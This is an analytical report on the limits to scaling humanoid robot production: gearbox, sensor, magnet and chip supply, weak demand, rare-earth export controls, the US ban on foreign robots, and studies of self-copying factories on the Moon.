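Humanoids use three main types of reducer. A planetary reducer, in which small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring, suits load-bearing joints such as the thighs. A cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, has a disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins. In a strain-wave reducer, or harmonic drive, an oval hub presses a thin, flexible gear against a rigid one. This design is compact enough for wrists and fingers.

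The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the robot in the study needs 6. It makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and the robot needs 4. Each type therefore sets the same production ceiling:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{4} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

The table lists the main ceilings on humanoid production from Denain and Rivière, who assume that robot makers get the entire world supply of each part. The last column shows how much that supply would have to grow to build 10 million humanoids a year.

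| Part | Humanoids a year at current supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
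| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

The screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, and some humanoids use them in place of muscles. Cameras, simple motion sensors, ordinary bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful enough that robot makers could easily buy 10 or even 100 times as many. The figures for the scarcer parts are rough, and the study's production estimates for the screws, sensors and motors are probably too low because manufacturers publish little data.

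A designer could swap one type of reducer for another, but this would not help much. The robot in the study has 22 reducers, and the world makes about 17 million of the three types combined. Even if the types were interchangeable, there would be enough for only about 770,000 robots.

New factories would help more. Based on manufacturers' current plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, they think output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. To grow that much in three years, output would have to multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which is fast but slower than the growth of American tank production during World War II. The makers of sensors and screws would have to expand at the same time, or a shortage of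 one of those parts would limit production to fewer than 2 million humanoids a year.

The final estimates also allow for the time it takes to build factories. If the shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 adding capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. The estimate of 5 million to 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030 is therefore lower than the 10 million to 30 million based on past shocks. More than 15 million would require unusual luck with reducers and probably robots with simple hands.

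Robot dogs would compete with humanoids for planetary reducers, since each dog needs 4. The study's central estimate is that 8 million to 15 million robot dogs a year could be made by the end of 2030. Five million humanoids and 8 million robot dogs would together need 62 million reducers, about 21 times current output. At the top of both ranges, they would need 120 million, or 40 times current output. That exceeds the study's estimate of what is plausible, so humanoids and robot dogs can't both reach the upper estimates unless designers find another gearbox for one of them.

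### Gears compared with chips

The study's published tables contain no ceiling for the on-board computer or its memory. This omission hardly changes the result for computers that fit inside the robot, because even if every robot used a 3-nanometre processor, the world's chip supply would allow about 150 million humanoids a year, 300 times the ceiling for reducers.

The omission matters more if capable robots need a lot of computing outside the body. SemiAnalysis' *Where does a robot think* describes DreamZero, an Nvidia model for controlling robots that needs two GB200 data-centre processors to run in real time. Together they hold about 370 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which takes as much manufacturing capacity to make as 1,500 GB of ordinary memory. If every robot needed its own pair, 10 million robots would use 37 percent of the world's 2026 memory capacity. With 5 percent of that capacity,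 makers could equip only 1.3 million robots, so memory could run out before reducers did.

This is probably too pessimistic, because DreamZero is a research model and engineers usually find ways to run such models on less hardware. Robots can also share processors. SemiAnalysis expects small companies with narrow tasks to favour models that fit on a Jetson, at least at first. Still, the robots in the study's scenario can do most manual work, and nobody knows how much computing that takes.

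Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to be easier to expand than chip production. Gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, about a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chipmaking, and they don't need cleanrooms. Chinese companies are also entering the market with lower margins and heavy investment, as they did with solar panels and car batteries. These companies are often in the same industrial district as their suppliers and customers, so they can improve designs faster than the Japanese companies that have long dominated the market.

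The consultancy McKinsey takes the opposite view in *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, also from April 2026. It describes strain-wave reducers as structurally harder to scale than electronics, where companies can add capacity quickly. Making the gears requires special tooling and measuring equipment, and customers test them at length before approving a new supplier.

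The two claims conflict less than they appear to. A leading-edge chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output, so Denain and Rivière are very likely right that chip production is slower to expand once existing factories are full. But McKinsey seems to mean electronics that companies can assemble from chips already in production. A million humanoids would need less than 1 percent of the world's chip supply but twice its supply of planetary reducers. In the next few years, making more robots will therefore require expanding gear production but mostly not chip production.

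McKinsey also ranks the mechanical parts differently from the Epoch AI study. It considers roller screws even riskier than strain-wave reducers, because few companies make them and designers have few substitutes. It is less concerned about cycloidal reducers, which share the study's lowest ceiling, because other industries already use them widely. The rankings differ partly because McKinsey considers how easily suppliers can expand, while the study's ceilings measure current output. Both put force or torque sensors among the scarcer parts, and McKinsey adds permanent magnets, most of which come from China.

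McKinsey finds that humanoid makers can get enough computer components but have difficulty combining them, because nobody sells a standard, safety-certified computer that coordinates a humanoid's joints and handles faults. A robot maker can buy a Jetson, but its engineers still have to connect it to dozens of motor controllers and show that the whole system is safe.

A surge of factory building in China would also depend on suppliers elsewhere. China has 40 percent of the world's capacity to make precision bearings and encoders, and 30 percent for the boards that drive motors, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. Chinese manufacturers could be ready to assemble more robots within months of a demand shock but still have to wait for parts from Japan or Germany.

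### Robots with better hands

The robot in the study has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and that such designs could increase the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. McKinsey puts the figure at 50 for both hands together. If each hand actuator needs a reducer, the total per robot rises from 22 to 72 by McKinsey's count and to 122 by Denain and Rivière's.

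If all the extra reducers are strain-wave gears, current output of 12 million a year would be enough for about 190,000 robots with 50 hand actuators each, or 107,000 with 100, instead of a million. Finger gears are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines may not be able to make them. If better hands tripled the need for every type of reducer, the number of humanoids that gear makers could support after a demand shock would fall from between 5 million and 15 million to between 1.7 million and 5 million.

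The need for chips would grow much less. At about 10 mature chips per joint, 50 more actuators would add 500 chips to the 1,500 or so already in the robot. World output of mature chips would still be enough for 500 million robots a year. Better hands would therefore make it even more likely that gears run out first.

Denain and Rivière doubt that hands will slow production growth much, because warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. They also note that robots from Physical Intelligence, an American company, perform precise tasks with simple grippers. But their demand shock begins when robots can do most manual tasks, and it isn't obvious that a robot with grippers could repair a car or cook in a restaurant. If the robots that cause the shock need complex hands, the study's parts list is for a different kind of robot.

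### Whether demand is the real limit

Many people in the industry think the main problem is not suppliers but weak demand, because today's humanoids aren't useful enough for many companies to want them. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, spoke of a "major humanoid hype cycle" in 2025 and criticised the industry's silence on safety, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). Agility's robot, Digit, had to work partly separated from people in Amazon's warehouses.

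Reliability is a large part of the problem. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots: Crossing the chasm from concept to commercial reality* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while a factory shift lasts 8 to 12. Two companies that tested humanoids found that the motors overheated after two to three hours, according to Humanoid.guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026). In one trial, a robot picked up and placed rubber parts with 85 percent success, at 12 seconds per part. At that rate, it would fail 45 times in 300 attempts each hour, and each failure may need a person to step in. TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026) puts humanoids' speed at about a fifth of a human worker's.

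Sales reflect these weaknesses. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing took 13 percent of humanoid shipments and logistics took 5 percent, about 4,000 robots in total, according to Counterpoint Research. Most third-quarter growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether the robots worked, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) reports that one Chinese theme-park operator may have about 1,000 robots by the end of the year.

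Much of the demand also comes from governments. Chinese public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related equipment in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and the Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times found that manufacturing capacity had outgrown commercial demand. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) instead cites limited capacity and high unit costs as obstacles to large deployments. The two sources could both be right, because a country can have many assembly lines and still be unable to make a good robot cheaply.

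Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots became capable, and they agree that most of today's are not, so none of this refutes the study. Demand could grow quickly if that changed. China's State Grid, a power utility, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids and other robots, and state media estimate that each will save at least $74,000 a year in labour costs. A $50,000 robot that saved that much would pay for itself in about eight months. Robot software is also improving fast. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* describes how OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose language model, taught itself to paint a picture with a robotic arm. The article also stresses that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

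Weak demand could still lower the study's estimate if it meant the industry was making fewer robots before the shock. If governments stopped buying and makers were building only 50,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, instead of 200,000, the range based on past shocks would fall from 10–30 million to 2.5–7.5 million.

So far output is growing about as fast as the study assumes. ITHome reports that shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026. That is a yearly rate of about 64,000, up from a yearly rate of 44,000 in the first half. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, output has to double about every 10 months from the third-quarter rate.

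These counts are uncertain, partly because research firms disagree about what to include. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone. Estimates for 2025 are closer together, ranging from Omdia's figure of just over 13,000, cited by Fortune (2026), to Bank of America's 20,000.

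Forecasts that assume no sudden leap in robots' abilities are much lower than the study's. TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. On the study's baseline, manufacturers could supply enough reducers for 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids by then, so even reducers might not limit production unless other industries bought most of them.

If the shock came, China's surplus of assembly lines would shorten the initial delay, but makers of precision parts have not built similar capacity ahead of orders. McKinsey finds that these suppliers have little reason to invest in dedicated production lines while volumes are so low, and that robot companies are too unsure of their sales to guarantee large orders.

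## Rare-earth magnets and trade restrictions on robots

Gear makers can end a shortage of reducers by building more factories. Magnets, however, can become scarce even when factories have spare capacity, because nearly all magnet factories are in China and the Chinese government controls their exports. In the weakest-link formula, export controls leave world supply *S* unchanged but reduce *a*, the share that robot makers can obtain. For a company that is refused a licence, *a* is zero. The US restricts imports too, and since July 2026 it has barred most new models of foreign-made mobile robots from its market.

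### Why robot joints use neodymium magnets

An electric motor turns because a magnetic field pushes on wires that carry a current. The force is

$$F = B \times I \times L$$

where *B* is the strength of the field, *I* the current and *L* the length of wire in the field. In most robot joints the field comes from permanent magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest kind on the market. Ferrite, the cheap ceramic in fridge magnets, gives about a third of the field. A motor of the same size would then need three times the current for the same force. Heat in the wires rises with the square of the current, so it would give off nine times as much heat.

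A bigger motor would avoid the heat but add weight where it hinders a robot most. Index.vn cites an estimate that an extra 200 grams at the ankle can have the effect of up to 1.3 kilograms. The magnets have to survive temperatures above 120°C, but ordinary neodymium magnets start to weaken at about 80°C. Manufacturers therefore add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths.

Index.vn's article, which draws on research by the bank Morgan Stanley, says a humanoid with 42 motors needs 3.5 to 4 kilograms of magnets, or about 90 grams per motor. The figure is second-hand, and a small robot with fewer joints would need much less. The world makes very roughly 250,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year. At 4 kilograms each, a million robots would use 1.6 percent of that and 10 million would use 16 percent. All the magnets together would be enough for about 62 million robots a year.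 That is more than 100 times the limit set by planetary reducers, but less than half the 150 million that 3-nanometre processors would allow.

The same article cites a claim by the research firm Adamas Intelligence that building hundreds of millions of robots a year could require 186 times today's magnet capacity. That figure doesn't fit with 4 kilograms of magnets per robot. At that weight, 500 million robots would need 2 million tonnes, or eight times current output, and a 186-fold expansion would be enough for more than 11 billion robots.

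China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The agency puts China's share of magnet manufacturing at about 94 percent. Factories elsewhere make the rest, around 15,000 tonnes a year, which is enough for 3.75 million humanoids if all of it went to robots, or 190,000 if 5 percent did.

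### China's export controls since April 2025

In April 2025, days after US President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) lists the seven, which include dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium. Plain neodymium magnets therefore needed no licence, but the heat-resistant ones used in robot joints did, because they contain dysprosium or terbium.

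Later that month, Musk told investors that the magnet problem had affected Optimus. Tesla was applying for a licence, and China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

On 9 October China greatly expanded its restrictions. Antena 3 reports that foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to ship goods between countries if the goods contained more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare-earth material. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) describes the threshold as a share of the product's value. By that measure, $26 worth of Chinese rare earths would have been enough to bring a $26,000 robot under the rule. The package also barred exports to military users and added controls on battery materials and industrial diamonds.

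Most of the export controls that China announced in October 2025 never took effect. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and on 7 November China suspended six of the October notices, which Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) lists by number. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

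The pause never covered the April licensing rules, so in early December 2026 a robot maker outside China could still need a licence for heat-resistant magnets, though not for goods it shipped between other countries. China has also suspended, until 27 January, its ban on selling gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, to the US, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In late November the US announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, in Miami.

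### How much output the controls cost

Carmakers provide the clearest cases of lost production. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. China's magnet exports that month were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, but they recovered over the summer as officials approved more licences.

There is little evidence of the restrictions' effect on robots beyond Musk's remark, and he didn't say how many robots were lost. Tesla missed its target of roughly 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025, but it also had unsolved design problems, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each cause contributed. Ten thousand robots need 40 tonnes of magnets, about 3 percent of what China exported even in May 2025. Export permission, rather than the quantity of magnets available, limited Tesla's supply.

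The rule covered magnets but not finished motors containing them, so some carmakers considered buying complete motors from China or sending their own there to have magnets fitted. A robot maker that did the same would move more of its work to China, which is the opposite of what the US government wants.

### Other motors and other magnet factories

Large motors can work without rare earths. BMW and Renault sell electric cars whose motors use electromagnets, coils that produce a magnetic field when current flows through them. But a robot's finger or wrist has little room for extra coils, and they would use power even while the robot stood still. A smaller change would be to keep joints cool enough to use magnets made without dysprosium or terbium, which would also avoid the April licensing rules. The robot would then have to work more slowly, pause more often or carry a cooling system.

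Niron Magnetics, an American company, makes magnets from iron and nitrogen. Its factory in Minnesota is due to open in 2027 with a capacity of 1,500 tonnes a year. These magnets lose their magnetism more easily than neodymium magnets in a strong opposing field, so they may suit loudspeakers and pumps sooner than robot joints.

Several companies are building ordinary neodymium magnet plants outside China. The last column of the table assumes that all the output goes to robots and that each robot needs 4 kilograms of magnets.

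| Company and place | Opening | Planned tonnes a year | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | September 2025 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| eVAC Magnetics, South Carolina | Late 2025 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| MP Materials, two plants in Texas | First open, second due in 2028 | 10,000 | 2.5 million |

Together they would make 14,000 tonnes, nearly doubling output outside China. Robot makers will get only part of this, since carmakers and defence companies contracted early for much of it. Magnet plants also need refined metal. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, in Malaysia in May 2025, but volumes of heavy rare earths outside China are still small.

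### The US ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale in the US, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, cited in the notice (FCC, 2026), requires the commission to list equipment that national security agencies have judged an unacceptable risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC that judgment the day before, citing dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that someone could spy through the robots or take control of them.

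A device on the FCC's list can't get the approval that most electronics need before import or sale. The definition of advanced robotic devices covers robots that move over the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. That includes humanoids, robot dogs and most robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes fixed industrial arms, road vehicles, drones and medical devices, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

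Models that the FCC had already approved can stay on sale, and the rule does not affect federal purchases, according to the agency's fact sheet (FCC, 2026). Manufacturers may update the software of approved models until at least January 2029, but they need a waiver to change the hardware. This could make the memory shortage harder to deal with, because a foreign maker would probably need a waiver to put a smaller Jetson module into an approved robot. Intel received the first hardware waiver for robots in October, for vehicles in its own factories, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

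The Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) can also exempt new models whose makers submit a plan to manufacture in the US. By late November, 71 companies had exemptions across all the listed product types, and the average review time had fallen from 40 days to 24, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). The seven robotics companies listed in Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026), from October, make products such as floor cleaners and warehouse vehicles, and none is a leading humanoid maker.

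### Effects on robot makers and laboratories

American companies can fall under the ban too. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the US and domestic parts account for more than 65 percent of its component costs, rising to 75 percent in 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026). For a robot with $26,000 of parts, that leaves $9,100 for foreign parts now and $6,500 from 2029. The $2,600 of chips in a typical humanoid would fit within either limit, but foreign actuators would not if they make up about half the cost of parts, as is common.

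Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain*, write that no one in the US currently makes the actuators that move a humanoid. American companies that use Chinese parts or assemble their robots overseas may therefore be unable to sell new models at home, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. If they make motors in the US, they will need to import the magnets separately, which China requires licenses to export. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that Hyundai Mobis plans an American plant to supply parts for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, but not until 2028.

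The immediate loss to Chinese makers is small. Unitree's current humanoids and robot dogs all have FCC approval, and 13.3 percent of its revenue came from the US in the latest period covered by its share prospectus, according to Ma (2026), in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Its next models are at risk. A Morningstar analyst quoted by Chan (2026), in *China’s robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025*, expects no material slowdown in China because its home market is large.

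Research laboratories have more to lose from trade restrictions. Bethel and colleagues report that 74 percent of Unitree's humanoids go to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Unitree's robot dogs are far cheaper than Boston Dynamics' more rugged Spot, which launched at $74,500. RoboStore, Unitree's main North American distributor, had sold more than 1,500 robots and worked with over 150 universities. It now plans to make its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026).

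Laboratories can keep buying approved models, so the ban will affect them gradually as those models age. Wiley says some may still import unapproved robots for research under existing exceptions, but the FCC has proposed cutting the limit on such imports from 4,000 units to 40. Bethel and colleagues see no clear route for universities to obtain unapproved robots. They propose one that would require registration, keep the robots off outside networks and prohibit resale.

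Supporters expect the ban to draw investment into American robot factories. Sceptics quoted in an article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) point out that restrictions on Chinese drones have not produced an American maker of cheap consumer drones. Few Chinese humanoids in the US do useful work yet, and most are used for entertainment or research. The ban therefore removes almost no robot labour from the economy today. It would matter much more if China were the first to build cheap robots that could do most manual work.

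The United States may impose tariffs on robots and industrial machinery. On 28 October Trump found that these imports threaten national security, but he ordered negotiations instead of duties. Officials have to report back by about 26 April 2027, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Unlike the FCC's list, this finding covers fixed machines and components, so a tariff could raise the price of imported gearboxes and of the machine tools American companies would need to make gearboxes themselves.

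### Nvidia computers in Chinese robots

US chip controls have so far mostly spared the computers inside robots. Under thresholds that the US adopted in 2023, a chip that is not meant for data centres needs a licence for China if its "total processing performance" reaches 4,800. This score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The larger Jetson Thor performs about 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so it scores

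$$1{,}035 \times 4 = 4{,}140$$

A successor only 16 percent faster would reach the limit. Nvidia would then have to get a licence, sell China a slower version or persuade the US government to raise the limit.

The controls have mattered more for training the AI models that run the robots, because training takes data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware reported that in November 2025 Trump was still refusing to let China have Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell, and that Beijing had told its biggest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI processors anyway. In January 2026 the US began to consider sales of the older H200 to China case by case. A Chinese company might therefore have enough computers for its robots but less computing power to improve their software.

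TrendForce reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Defense added Unitree to its list of companies it links to the Chinese military. That list mainly restricts business with the Pentagon and does not by itself stop Nvidia from supplying Unitree. If the Commerce Department added Unitree to its Entity List, Nvidia would need a licence to supply it. That listing would also disrupt American research, because a humanoid design that Nvidia published in June for other developers uses a Unitree body.

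Chinese robot makers have alternatives to Nvidia's robot computers. D-Robotics, a spin-off from the car-chip company Horizon Robotics, sells one rated at up to 128 trillion operations a second and has announced another rated at 560 trillion. Nvidia rates its previous-generation AGX Orin at 275 trillion, though these ratings are not all measured in quite the same way. Developers switching from Nvidia would also have to rewrite software that depends on its CUDA platform.

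US chip controls are more likely to make Chinese robots less capable than to make them scarce. Chinese factories can process tens of thousands of wafers a month at around 7 nanometres. With one processor per robot and 100 good processors per wafer, building a million robots a year would take about 830 wafers a month. More of the Chinese chips may be faulty, but even 25 good ones per wafer would raise that to only about 3,300.

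### Magnets compared with chips

| | Neodymium magnets | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | China makes about 94% and refines 91% of the rare earths | TSMC makes most advanced logic chips, and three companies sell nearly 90% of DRAM |
| Time to add capacity | Two to three years for a plant, often a decade for a new mine | Three to five years for a factory to reach full output |
| Substitutes | Weaker magnets or heavier motors | Older processors, less memory or remote computing |
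| Six months' stock for 5,000 robots a year | 10 tonnes, about $1 million | 2,500 Thor T5000 modules, $12.5 million |

At an assumed price of $100 a kilogram, the magnet stockpile is cheap, and it takes up little space. But a company has to build it before the government tightens controls, because Chinese licences can require buyers to state who will use the magnets and what for. Magnets are also shaped for a particular motor, so redesigning the motor can make a stockpile useless.

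The US depends on foreign suppliers for both chips and rare-earth magnets. It fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, according to a government finding reported in *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (Ransdell 2026). Most of the rest come from friendly countries, but a war over Taiwan could cut off the most advanced chips, and making more magnets domestically would not replace them.

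### Why political limits are hard to forecast

The strength of ferrite, the time it takes to open a mine and the output of existing plants are physical limits. They change slowly, and forecasters can estimate them from measurements and construction schedules, but export licences and import bans can change overnight. China suspended its October 2025 controls within 30 days of announcing them.

A single average forecast can also mislead. Suppose magnet supply would let makers outside China build 3.1 million robots a year with normal trade (5 percent of the absolute ceiling), but only 190,000 if China stopped all exports. With a 20 percent chance of a complete stop, the average is about 2.5 million, which neither outcome would produce. Separate forecasts for open and closed trade would be more useful, though the 20 percent would still be a guess about what governments will do.

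Export controls also change the physical limits over time by encouraging magnet production outside China. High prices and fear of another cut-off are driving investment in new plants in Texas and Estonia, and each time China restricts exports, its customers have more reason to reduce their dependence. But if trade stays open and Chinese magnets stay cheap, the new plants may struggle to find buyers. The US government has therefore guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in these magnets.

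## Machines that make their own parts, except the chips

A robot maker that could make its own magnets and gears would be much less vulnerable to an export ban. Some engineers have gone further and designed machines that make their own parts, so that each one can build a copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such self-copying in the 1940s and 1950s. He imagined a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks out the parts listed on its instruction tape and joins them into a duplicate of itself. These parts were supplied ready-made, so the model did not deal with the harder problem of making them.

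A self-copying system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. It has to import the rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts" because, like vitamins, they are needed in small amounts but can't be made internally. Chips are the most common example.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a 1980 NASA summer study. One team designed an automatic factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed". It would spend a year setting itself up, then make 100 tonnes of new factory a year, enough for a complete copy. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and casting machines and lasers would turn those into parts for robots to assemble. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much.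 The one-year copying time was a working assumption.

The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Nobody had a parts list, so the team assumed an average weight of 0.1 kilograms per part. The team argued only that the factory could plausibly make every part. Proving it would probably have taken tens of thousands of hours of work, even for a simpler system.

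The team aimed for 100 percent closure in materials, parts and energy, and its design included a 7-tonne chip plant, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The 7-tonne figure is little more than a guess. It came from a personal communication, and the study's main table allows only 3 tonnes for electronics. It also dates from a time when a leading processor had tens of thousands of transistors, compared with tens of billions today. A single EUV lithography machine weighs more than the whole 100-tonne seed.

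The chip plant would also have had to work fast. The team estimated that the seed's computers needed 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes. That would have taken about 4 million of the 64-kilobit memory chips of 1980, so a factory that copied itself in a year would have had to make a chip every eight seconds. The team called the requirement to make parts fast enough "throughput closure".

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

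Earlier designs for space factories, which were not meant to copy themselves, relied on imports that Freitas and Gilbreath call "vitamin parts". The factories could supply 90 to 96 percent of what they needed. The rest included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to make but light enough to launch. One design described by the National Space Society would have produced about 100,000 tonnes of satellite parts a year, with 7,800 tonnes of materials and components from Earth.

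Freitas and Gilbreath say that even a factory that copies itself might find it cheaper to import 5 to 10 percent of what it needs. They calculated that a factory on the Moon could get more than 90 percent of the necessary materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil if the factory were designed around 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms if it used the same 84 elements as American industry. Most of the extra soil would be processed for traces of rare elements, which a rocket could bring in a small box.

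Parts present a similar problem. Each machine that engineers add to make a missing part has parts of its own, and the factory may not be able to make those either. Suppose a design starts with *P* kinds of parts, and making each kind requires *r* new kinds on average. The full list is then

$$P + rP + r^2P + \dots = \frac{P}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 0.5, the list doubles, and if *r* is 0.9, it grows tenfold. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't reach full closure, as Freitas and Zachary (1981) point out. Chips raise *r* more than most parts do, because they require lithography machines, very pure chemicals and cleanrooms that the factory would need for little else. This is a good reason to leave chips until last.

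### How imports limit growth

If a system makes a share *c* of its own mass, one kilogram of imports is enough for 1/(1 − *c*) kilograms of machine. The table applies this to the lunar factory. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 512 after ten working years, and they would build another 51,200 tonnes of factories the following year. The last column shows how much they would have to import that year.

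| Share of mass made locally | Machine per imported kilogram | Imports needed by 512 factories |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 kg | 5,120 tonnes |
| 95% | 20 kg | 2,560 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 kg | 512 tonnes |
| 99.5% | 200 kg | 256 tonnes |

At 95 percent closure, the first copy needs only 5 tonnes of imports, but the 512 factories together need about as much as a hundred Apollo missions could carry. Imports have to double every year along with the number of factories. If rockets could deliver only 5 tonnes a year, the Moon would gain one factory a year. Raising closure to 99 percent would allow five a year, but the number of factories would still grow by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling.

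In the weakest-link formula, higher closure reduces *n*, the amount of the scarce part that each machine needs, but it does not change how fast the supply of that part grows. Going from 95 to 99 percent closure allows five times as many machines, or 2.3 extra doublings, so a system that doubles every year would reach the import limit 2.3 years later. After that, if the supply of imports grew by 15 percent a year, the number of new machines made each year would also grow by 15 percent.

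### Building up to chips on the Moon

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan designed around this problem. The plan would start by sending a 7.7-tonne set of machines to the Moon, including eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled by people on Earth. This set could not copy itself, but it would make a cruder second generation out of poor-quality metal. Each later generation would make something more advanced than itself.

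| Generation | Electronics from Earth | Electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines | None |
| 2 | Finished electronics boxes | Later, crude parts such as resistors |
| 3 | Chips | Circuit boards, casings and simple parts (90%) |
| 4 | Chips | 95%, and the first lithography machines |
| 5 | 1% | Chips |
| 6 | None | Everything |

Chips come near the end because they need so much other equipment. The third generation would have to make 80 tonnes of construction machinery, ten times the mass of the first shipment, so that the fourth could build dust-free buildings for chipmaking. The first lithography machines would run on chips from Earth, and the first lunar chips would have fewer transistors than Earth's.

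The masses in the plan show why Metzger and colleagues want to make chips on the Moon. Electronics account for about 390 kilograms, or 5 percent, of the first 7.7 tonnes. In the fastest version of the plan, 41 tonnes launched from Earth grow into an industry of 40,000 tonnes. If electronics still made up 5 percent of that and all came from Earth, rockets would have to bring 2,000 tonnes. If chips are a tenth of the mass of the electronics, importing only the chips would still take 200 tonnes, about five times as much as the whole plan launches.

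Printing speed also limits the plan. Commercial printers then printed 0.1 kilograms an hour. At that rate, each generation could take as long as ten years to build the next, and a 300-kilogram printer running 70 percent of the time would need about six months to print its own weight. Metzger and colleagues give three months, which doesn't match their other figures. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the system has to copy those too. The plan therefore uses printers partly to make moulds, in which robots can cast metal parts much faster than they could be printed.

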